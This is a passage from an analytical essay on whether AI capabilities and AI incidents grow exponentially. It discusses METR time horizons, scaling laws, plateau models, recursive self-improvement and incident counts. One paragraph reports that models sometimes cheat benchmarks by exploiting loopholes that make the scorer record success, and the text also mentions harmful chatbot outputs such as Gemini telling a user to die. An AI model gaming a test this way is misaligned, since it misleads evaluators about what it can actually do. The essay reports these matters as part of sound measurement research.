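|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4 minutes | 9% |
| 1 | 115 | 32 minutes | 37% |
| 2 | 130 | 4.3 hours | 78% |
| 3 | 145 | 34 hours | 96% |
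| 4 | 160 | 273 hours | 99% |

All three columns follow from the same assumption about the models, but they give different impressions of progress. A reader who saw only the horizons would think progress was accelerating rapidly, while one who saw only the last column would think it had peaked in the second year and almost stopped by the fourth.

The last column is also the one most closely related to accidents. In this example, the failure rate on one-hour tasks falls from 22% in year 2 to 4.5% in year 3 and 0.8% in year 4. The progress that rapidly lengthens the horizon also makes failure at any fixed task rarer, so total failures rise only if heavier use or harder tasks outweigh that decline.

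Any steadily rising score can be rescaled like this. Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line, and other functions bend a straight line into an S, but the ranking of the models stays the same. Gregory Lewis (2026) therefore argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure the distances between them. Deciding whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. A growth factor also requires a meaningful zero, which Celsius lacks, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

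### Hours as a unit

METR's defenders can reply that hours of human work are not an arbitrary scale, because they have a true zero and employers pay for them. A system that can do a day's work without help is useful in a way that one needing new instructions every ten minutes is not, however the axis is scaled. Measuring in hours also allows comparisons between models too far apart in ability for any ordinary benchmark to cover. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that a test easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, could not challenge a model that writes complex programs. METR instead combined three sets of tasks, the easiest of which take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and put them on one scale by timing people.

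This reply seems right, and it makes "the horizon doubles every few months" a meaningful statement about the length of tasks. But it doesn't show that a system with twice the horizon is twice as capable, let alone twice as dangerous.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. The model in the example above has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes, but its horizon is only 26 minutes at 80%, about 4 minutes at 95%, and 38 seconds at 99%. This is a strong argument against trusting a system with two days' work because it has a 16-hour horizon, but a weaker one against the growth rate. If β stays the same from model to model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and doubles just as often. METR's 80% chart has a similar slope at a much lower level. The level matters a great deal for safety, since few people would accept a machine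 that fails one time in five at anything that could injure them.

The longest tasks are the least well measured. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people completing only five of them and estimated how long the others would take. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) explains why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the suite was nearly saturated.

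Cheating also complicates the scoring, because models sometimes exploit a loophole that makes the scoring program record a success when they haven't done the task. METR revised or dropped some tasks partly because they were too easy to cheat on. Suppose a model passes 60% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, but a third of those passes are cheats. The horizon is longer than 16 hours if METR counts the cheats as successes, but shorter if it counts them as failures, which lowers the success rate to 40%. Neither choice is obviously correct, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the loopholes.

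*Against the METR graph*, a critique by Nathan Witkin published in Transformer, argues that METR timed a small and biased sample of its peers. It also stresses that the tasks differ from real work in ways METR acknowledges: a program must be able to score the answer, nobody else is involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely carry a heavy penalty. The last difference makes the horizon a poor guide to accidents, because a driver who misjudges a gap often can't try again the way a programmer who breaks something in a test environment can.

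Some evidence suggests that progress on real work has been slower. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizon on their research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. These were tasks that somebody needed done, but four months of data from one company can't settle the matter. Staff may also hand over messier tasks as models improve, which would hold down the measured horizon.

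METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

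METR has also tried measuring AI capability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI system achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. A growth factor can't be calculated from a starting value of zero, so we can't yet tell from this measure whether progress is exponential.

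### The Berkeley reanalysis

METR's logistic curve assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time its human length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026 on METR's own data, covering 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They considered four statistical models:

- METR's original method, with a separate α and β for each AI system
- a variant, also from METR, in which all systems share one β, which served as the baseline
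- Model 1, which replaces log₂ t with a flexible rising curve that the data determine
- Model 2, which adds a separate difficulty for each task and allows for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs

A system's repeated runs on the same task have more similar outcomes than METR's method assumes. If the runs were independent, they would all have the same outcome about 60% of the time. In the data, they all have the same outcome 83% of the time, so eight runs provide less information than eight independent runs would.

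Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by fitting each one to about four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. Models 1 and 2 beat the baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the difference is too small to distinguish from noise.

They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. This is an example of Lewis's complaint that equal distances on the axis don't always stand for equal gains.

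The upward trend survives. Release dates play no part in any of the four models, so the exponential growth is a pattern in the data and not something the method builds in, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge it. For the strongest systems the old and new curves nearly coincide. (Whether the trend will level off is a separate dispute.)

When they plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes through the flexible curve, and rescaled it to fit, the points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be tracking a general ability score, expressed in minutes. On its own scale, that ability has risen along a nearly straight line, much like the ECI, and the growth becomes exponential only when ability is converted into minutes.

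Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are realistic, so their work doesn't answer Witkin. They also warn that nobody knows how difficulty behaves beyond 30 hours, where there may be another flat or steep stretch. The approach may fail altogether outside software. They cite work by METR on video understanding and by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, and both found that human time predicts AI success poorly. They suggest that human time may not be the right measure for robots at all. The best evidence for exponential capability thus comes from programming, not from the factories and roads where the standard examples of automation accidents occurred.

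### What more compute buys

The argument about harm also depends on growth in compute causing growth in capability. Genewein and colleagues consider two outcomes possible, along with anything in between. If each new step in capability takes several times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute yields only linear progress. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially too.

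Effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, and capability can grow linearly on one measure while growing exponentially on another. Each tenfold increase in compute has coincided with a gain of 14 to 15 points on the ECI, which is linear growth, and with a time horizon 3.6 to 17 times as long, which is close to growth in proportion to compute. This correlation doesn't prove that compute caused the gains. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because effective compute includes algorithmic progress, and estimates of that progress rely partly on benchmark scores.

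Scaling laws give more direct evidence. Researchers train models of different sizes and measure their loss, which for a language model indicates how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The loss typically falls as a power of compute:

loss = L₀ + a × C^(−k)

In the formula L = L₀ + aC^(−k), L is the loss, C is compute, L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, a is a constant, and k is a small exponent. The second term is the reducible loss. If k is 0.05, for illustration, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. Halving it takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or roughly a million times. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes 8.6 years.

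A modest drop in errors can matter more in long tasks. Suppose a system has a small probability e of making a fatal mistake at each step. It then has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69/e steps, so halving e doubles the length of task it can manage. But if e fell only as fast as the reducible loss in the example, the horizon would grow by about 8% a year, far below METR's figures, so something else must have contributed. METR credits the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and to models' ability to adapt to their mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Better training methods can improve all of these without a larger computer.

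Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted improvements very well over limited ranges but have also broken down in places. The laws are best at predicting a model's loss, which is not a measure of harm.

Some older fields have long records of results that people care about. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected data on computing power and performance in five of these fields for *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*.

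| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Share of variation that compute explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | drilling success up by 43 percentage points | 85% |

In each field, performance improved linearly while compute grew exponentially. The US weather service's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Its three-day temperature forecasts were off by 5.8 degrees in 1972 and 3.0 degrees in 2017. Gains were linear partly because doubling the resolution of a weather model takes eight times the calculation, and the number of possible positions multiplies with each move a chess program looks ahead.

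Some of these estimates are fragile. The protein figure depends on five data points. The oil figure comes from BP, the only one of four companies with enough reliable data, and it holds only after adjusting for easy wells running out. BP's computers became about 200,000 times as powerful in 21 years. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that would have added more than 200 points to its success rate if drilling hadn't become harder. Compute and performance also both rise over time in all five fields, so the correlation alone doesn't show that more compute caused the gains. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on engineering experiments, such as the weather service's tests of what happens when a forecast runs for longer.

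Here too, whether growth is exponential depends on the units. In the Elo rating system, each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 242 points, which multiplies those odds by 10^(242/400), or about 4. Chess programs improved linearly in Elo points and exponentially in odds, though more slowly than their computers did.

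In *AI Dangers* (2017), the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the linguist Shalom Lappin argue against Kurzweil's followers that inferring the growth of intelligence from the growth of hardware is a misplaced analogy. Progress in AI, they write, "has not been exponential in any meaningful sense" and comes in irregular and often unanticipated spurts. They accept that processing power and large amounts of data drove the advances of the time, but stress that those advances were in narrow tasks with labelled training data.

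They are right that facts about chips don't entail facts about intelligence, but their description of AI is badly out of date. Language models now learn from unlabelled text and handle a wide range of tasks, and METR's series has followed a fairly steady exponential for years. Whether that growth is "meaningful" depends on whether hours are a good unit for measuring capability.

Recent evidence suggests that capability growth can also speed up for reasons other than compute. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the scores of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025. If so, the steady rise of 14 points a year on the ECI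 describes public models better than the models laboratories have in-house. Zvi Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could instead show one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

METR ruled out additional compute as the source of the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders largely have to trust it.

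## How far can these trends be extrapolated?

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, growth could become faster than exponential. It could also slow down, because nothing grows exponentially forever in a finite world. Bacteria in a dish, for example, double at regular intervals until they run out of food or space. How long AI can keep up its pace depends on how far away its limits are, and we can learn almost nothing about that from the early part of a growth curve.

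### Why early data hide the ceiling

The standard formula for growth that levels off is the logistic curve:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. At time t₀, the inflection point, the curve reaches half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. The growth rate at any moment is

r × (1 − y/K)

On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is still 99% of its initial value at 1% of the ceiling and 90% at 10% of the ceiling. It falls to 50% only at the halfway point.

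The three series below start at 1 and initially double every year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 4,503 | 891 |

After seven years, the series with the lowest ceiling is only 11% below the exponential, but after ten it is at half the exponential's value. METR couldn't detect an 11% gap in its time horizons, since its uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 2.8 to 12 hours.

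Logistic growth slows quickly once the slowdown begins. A logistic curve takes 3.2 of its initial doubling times to rise from 10% to 50% of its ceiling, and another 3.2 to reach 90%, where its growth rate is a tenth of the initial rate. If the time horizon follows such a curve and initially doubles every four months, its growth rate could fall from nearly the initial rate to a tenth of it in about two years.

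### A forecast of a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. METR had tried a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

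They also propose an explanation. In their account, two technologies drove progress, and each follows its own S-curve:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term covers what a model gains from more data, larger size and ordinary training. The reasoning term covers the gains from training a model to work through a problem step by step before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. The reasoning term is zero for models without this training. The terms multiply because reasoning amplifies a strong base model and helps little without one. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base term and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning term.

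Ge and colleagues compare the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and METR's horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

The paper warns that its comparison with METR's exponential isn't rigorous, because its two-part model has more parameters and is therefore easier to fit. The paper also scores every curve on the same data used to fit it.

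The choice of error measure matters at least as much. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so missing by 10% counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Squared error on the horizons themselves gives almost all the weight to the strongest models, because 10% of two hours is 12 minutes, while 10% of a few seconds is less than a second. A low squared error therefore mostly means that the curve passes close to the last few points. The single logistic curve was also the only one chosen to minimise this error, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

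Results published since then count heavily against a single logistic curve with its inflection point in June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the time horizon should never exceed twice its June 2025 level. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 3.6 hours in METR's January update, which puts the ceiling at about 7 hours at most. METR then measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.6 result alone would not have refuted the curve, because its confidence interval extends down to 5 hours, but the Mythos result is far above the ceiling.

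The two-part model has not had a proper test. Until early July 2026, its forecast is nearly the same as METR's long-run exponential, and both were too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 3.6 hours gives about 8 hours by April 2026, half the lower bound for Mythos. After July, the two-part model flattens while METR's exponential keeps rising. But Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart ended with Mythos in May, so it has no horizons from the period when the two forecasts differ.

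Other measures are mixed. The Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising by 14 points a year in September 2026, while Naam's data on research tasks at OpenAI show slow growth since June. Neither is decisive so soon after the predicted inflection point. The reasoning term can at most double after that date, so the fitted model allows about one more doubling of the horizon, plus whatever the base term still adds. A reliable measurement of a horizon of several hundred hours would refute the model.

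### S-curves on top of S-curves

A field can keep advancing after one of its technologies reaches its ceiling. Suppose three technologies each double the field's capability every year while they are young. Together they multiply capability by 8 a year. As they level off one by one, the factor falls to 4, then 2, then 1, when growth stops. But if a new technology arrives whenever an old one levels off, the factor stays at 8. Total growth is then exponential even though each technology follows an S-curve.

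Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this. The product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially until the first inflection point, more and more slowly until the last, and hardly at all afterwards. The theorem assumes a fixed number of technologies, so whether the exponential continues depends on whether new ones keep arriving. Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field.

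There is some evidence that progress doesn't depend on rare breakthroughs. Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes rather than a few inventions such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. A trend built on hundreds of small improvements is less likely to stop suddenly than one that needs an advance as large as reasoning every few years. There is also a precedent for sustained growth in computing itself. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites studies which found that computers improved even faster than exponentially over very long periods.

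The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that AI will soon run into limits in chips, algorithms and knowledge at the same time. After a system has absorbed most books and much of the internet, it must produce new knowledge to improve further. That requires experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. The essay expects AI to level off near the sum of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude".

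A commenter on the essay accepts the S-curve but expects its top to be far above human level. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, much slower than computer chips. People also learn from far less data than language models do, which shows that more efficient ways of learning exist. The disagreement is therefore about K, the height of the curve's ceiling. A single constraint is enough to end exponential growth eventually, but the growth could still last another three years, so the essay's general argument can't settle the disagreement.

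The point about experiments is more persuasive for some fields than others. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check an answer quickly, so an AI system can practise without waiting for the outside world. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that software can verify. A robot that has to learn how people behave on a factory floor cannot practise this way. AI could therefore keep improving rapidly at software while levelling off in the places where machines injure people.

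### When AI speeds up AI research

If a quantity's doubling time keeps shrinking, its growth is faster than exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 years

Hyperbolic growth, a simple form of what mathematicians call a singularity, would reach infinity on a finite date. Genewein and colleagues expect some kind of friction to stop growth in any real system long before then, producing an S-curve. They say nobody knows when this would happen to the automation of AI research, which has only just begun.

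The mechanism that could shorten the doubling time is a feedback loop: better AI does more research, and the research produces better AI. Working against it, each further improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the loop must be for progress to accelerate even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Their estimate works as follows:

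1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling the research effort eventually doubles efficiency.
2. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points.
3. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must double research output again. That takes a gain of roughly 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. The index rose 16 points over that period, so the gain works out at 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers'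 own impressions. On these numbers the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they believe it has been getting stronger.

The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that range from a factor of 1.5 a year, for small models, to a factor of 10. A factor below 3 would raise the threshold above 15% per point. A factor of 10, with the same growth in research inputs, would lower it to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would then be enough.

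In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research that each unit of compute yields on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI can do only some of the tasks, the people working on the rest limit the overall pace, however efficient the AI is. If AI can do nearly all of them but does not become more efficient, a fixed stock of chips cannot provide enough compute for them.

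Tadepalli calculates a return for each of these conditions, and each must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate indefinitely. He estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but this share is 0% among the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments, so the 49% is not the probability of an explosion in the real world. He also models what would eventually happen as AI keeps improving, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself at its present strength.

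The laboratories' own measurements show AI playing a rapidly growing part in research. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models.
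- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster research became. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and a share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. In a METR survey, technical workers put their gain at between 1.4-fold and twofold, well below the figure from Anthropic's engineers. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier is more relevant to the argument, but it covers only one company.

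The loop could also weaken, because better ideas may need more compute to test and some improvements run out quickly. For example, software that already runs at half its theoretical efficiency can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at and is then held back by the rest.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics and applies it to improvements in AI. If the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and if it is below 1, the effect dies out. The speed of progress isn't enough to tell how far the trends can be extrapolated, because progress can be fast with a number below 1 if developers keep adding money and chips. The number can also rise above 1 before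 anybody sees an acceleration.

Even a strong loop might not affect every kind of AI, because it requires only that AI get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could plausibly accelerate first in programming, mathematics and other work whose answers are easy to check, while messier fields lag behind. Such an acceleration would change the risk from software much sooner than the risk from delivery robots.

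### How errors grow with time

Even if growth stays exponential for the next three years, the forecast depends on which of METR's doubling times one uses.

196 days: 2^(1,095/196) ≈ 48

89 days: 2^(1,095/89) ≈ 5,000

If tasks start at 16 hours, growth by a factor of 48 brings them to about 770 hours, or four and a half months of full-time work. Growth by a factor of 5,000 brings them to 80,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work. The ratio between the two forecasts also grows exponentially, from nearly 5 after one year to 22 after two and about 105 after three.

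Forecasts of dates are much less sensitive to the growth rate. METR predicted in its original study that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. That takes ten months at the faster rate and 22 at the slower one, so the horizon would reach a month in early 2027 or early 2028. People who disagree by a factor of 100 about AI's level in three years may disagree by only a year about when it reaches a particular milestone.

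If harm grew in proportion to the time horizon, forecasts of harm would be as uncertain as forecasts of the horizon, and harm in three years could be 48 or 5,000 times what it is today. If harm instead rose by 0.37% for each 1% increase in the horizon, it would be about 4 or 23 times today's level. That range is narrower but still too wide for an insurer to set a price.

### How well past trends held up

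Farmer and Lafond tested how well simple extrapolation predicts technology costs. They gathered cost data for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they repeatedly picked a past date, extended the trend of the previous five yearly changes, and compared the forecast with what happened. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

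They assume that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and that shocks accumulate. The typical error of a forecast, also on a logarithmic scale, is then

K × √[(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)]

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, not the ceiling of a logistic curve. The number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend is m, and τ is the number of years ahead being forecast. In the last bracket, the τ term comes from future shocks and the τ²/m term from error in the estimated trend. Future shocks contribute more in forecasts of less than m years, and error in the estimated trend contributes more in longer ones.

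The formula described the actual errors well once it was adjusted for shocks that partly persist into the next year. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. These results support extrapolation. In 2013, for example, the method gave only about a 5% chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than they were then.

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. Solar panels improved by about 10% a year, and their progress typically deviated from that trend by about 15% a year. DNA sequencing improved far faster than anything else in the data and also had the largest deviations. If AI's time horizon followed the same pattern, a three-year forecast based on seven years of data and a doubling time of 196 days would have a central estimate of 48-fold growth. That forecast would typically be off by a factor of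 about 13 in either direction, giving a range of roughly 4-fold to 600-fold growth.

That calculation applies their results beyond the data behind them, because the time horizon isn't a cost and has grown faster than any technology in their data. METR's points also lie closer to the trend line than they would with shocks of this size, so the true error may be smaller.

The choice of sample makes extrapolation look more reliable in one way. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide which ones were improving, and a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had that history. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Experts didn't predict nuclear costs well either, and for several decades their forecasts for the US were too low by a factor of about three.

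Checking a forecast against a second method gives limited protection against error. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compares extrapolation over time with Wright's law, which predicts costs from the total amount produced so far. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. AI forecasts based on dates and those based on compute may also share their errors, since compute has itself grown steadily over time. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

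### How forecasts about AI have fared

The record for AI is much shorter. One of the most detailed forecasts is the AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project's own review, concludes that the forecast quantities moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change expected to take one year takes about a year and a half.

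| Prediction in AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue of $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion for the leading company in June 2025 | reached in October 2025 |

The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged and which version of the forecast is used for comparison. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, with a median of 84%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a graph that AI Futures Project published with an error. The forecasters also did the grading. This matters most for the qualitative predictions, the majority of which they consider on pace.

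One of the scenario's forecasts was that deployed chatbots would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. AI Futures Project names a possible counterexample from 2025, the "MechaHitler" episode involving xAI's chatbot Grok, but is unsure whether it counts, because users partly provoked the behaviour and the forecast covered only unprompted incidents.

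Other forecasters also expected too much from AI in 2025 on some measures. Participants in one survey predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much in response to the overestimates. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts.

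The boldest individual predictions did worst. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. The same source records a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. None did in 2025, but a 60% forecast should fail two times in five, so one failure is weak evidence about the forecaster's accuracy.

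Long-range AI forecasts have changed a great deal before anyone could check them against outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, describes large surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023. Between those years, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the expected wait for general AI fell from about 50 years to about five.

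A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so repeated revisions toward earlier dates suggest that past forecasts put AI too far in the future. But the AI Futures Project's expected dates moved later during 2025. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the median dates for AI outperforming people at every task and for AI automating all labour were 69 years apart.

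## Are recorded AI incidents growing exponentially, and what do the counts measure?

Few of these forecasts cover how often AI systems will hurt people. Writers on that question usually cite the AI Incident Database, the public collection that lists the Baunatal death as incident 24. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) republishes the database's yearly totals in the AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The total was 149 for 2023 and 233 for 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 for 2025.

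The count grew by a factor of 1.56 from 2023 to 2024 and 1.55 from 2024 to 2025, so it doubles about every 1.6 years. Training compute for frontier language models has grown faster, by a factor of about 5 a year. If incidents had grown at that rate, they would have risen from 149 in 2023 to 3,725 in 2025. Recorded incidents rose by about 0.28% for each 1% rise in training compute. The figure is 0.37% if we instead use Stanford HAI's growth factor of 3.3 a year for AI computing power since 2022.

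At face value, recorded incidents are growing quickly, but much more slowly than compute. It is harder to establish whether the growth is exponential and whether it reflects growth in harm.

### Three points and several curves

The two growth factors are nearly equal, which is consistent with exponential growth, but other curves fit the three points just as well. The table extends the series in three ways. The straight line adds 129 a year, the latest increase. The quadratic curve passes through all three points, and its yearly increase grows by 45 each year. The exponential multiplies the count by 1.56 each year.

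| Year | Straight line | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 491 | 536 | 564 |
| 2028 | 749 | 1,019 | 1,371 |
| 2030 | 1,007 | 1,682 | 3,330 |

The quadratic and the exponential differ by only 5% in 2026, yet by 2030 one is twice the other.

Chance variation makes it hard to rule out even linear growth. If incidents occur independently, a yearly count typically varies by about its square root, which is 15 for a count of 233. A straight line through the 2023 and 2024 counts gives 317 for 2025, and the database recorded 45 more. Random variation in the three counts would typically produce a difference of 38, so a difference of 45 is not unusual.

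Booth (2026) reported in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. That implies a fourth data point of roughly 104 incidents in 2022, and yearly increases since then of about 45, 84 and 129. With this point added, a straight line fits poorly, but the quadratic still fits about as well as the exponential because the increases grow by a similar amount each time.

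### Editors and software

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. If it does, they either open a new entry or add the report to an existing one. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, an average of more than four reports per incident.

The AI Incident Database's founders contrast their method with American aviation, where the law requires operators to report accidents. AI had no such requirement, so they collected cases notorious enough to appear in the popular or research press. They call the result a record of "public incidents", not of all incidents. The database also relies on volunteers to submit reports, and AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a leaderboard to encourage them. The count can therefore be higher in a year when volunteers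 have more time.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies on software instead. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the process starts:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day.
2. It groups articles about the same happening into one event and tags the event with its subjects.
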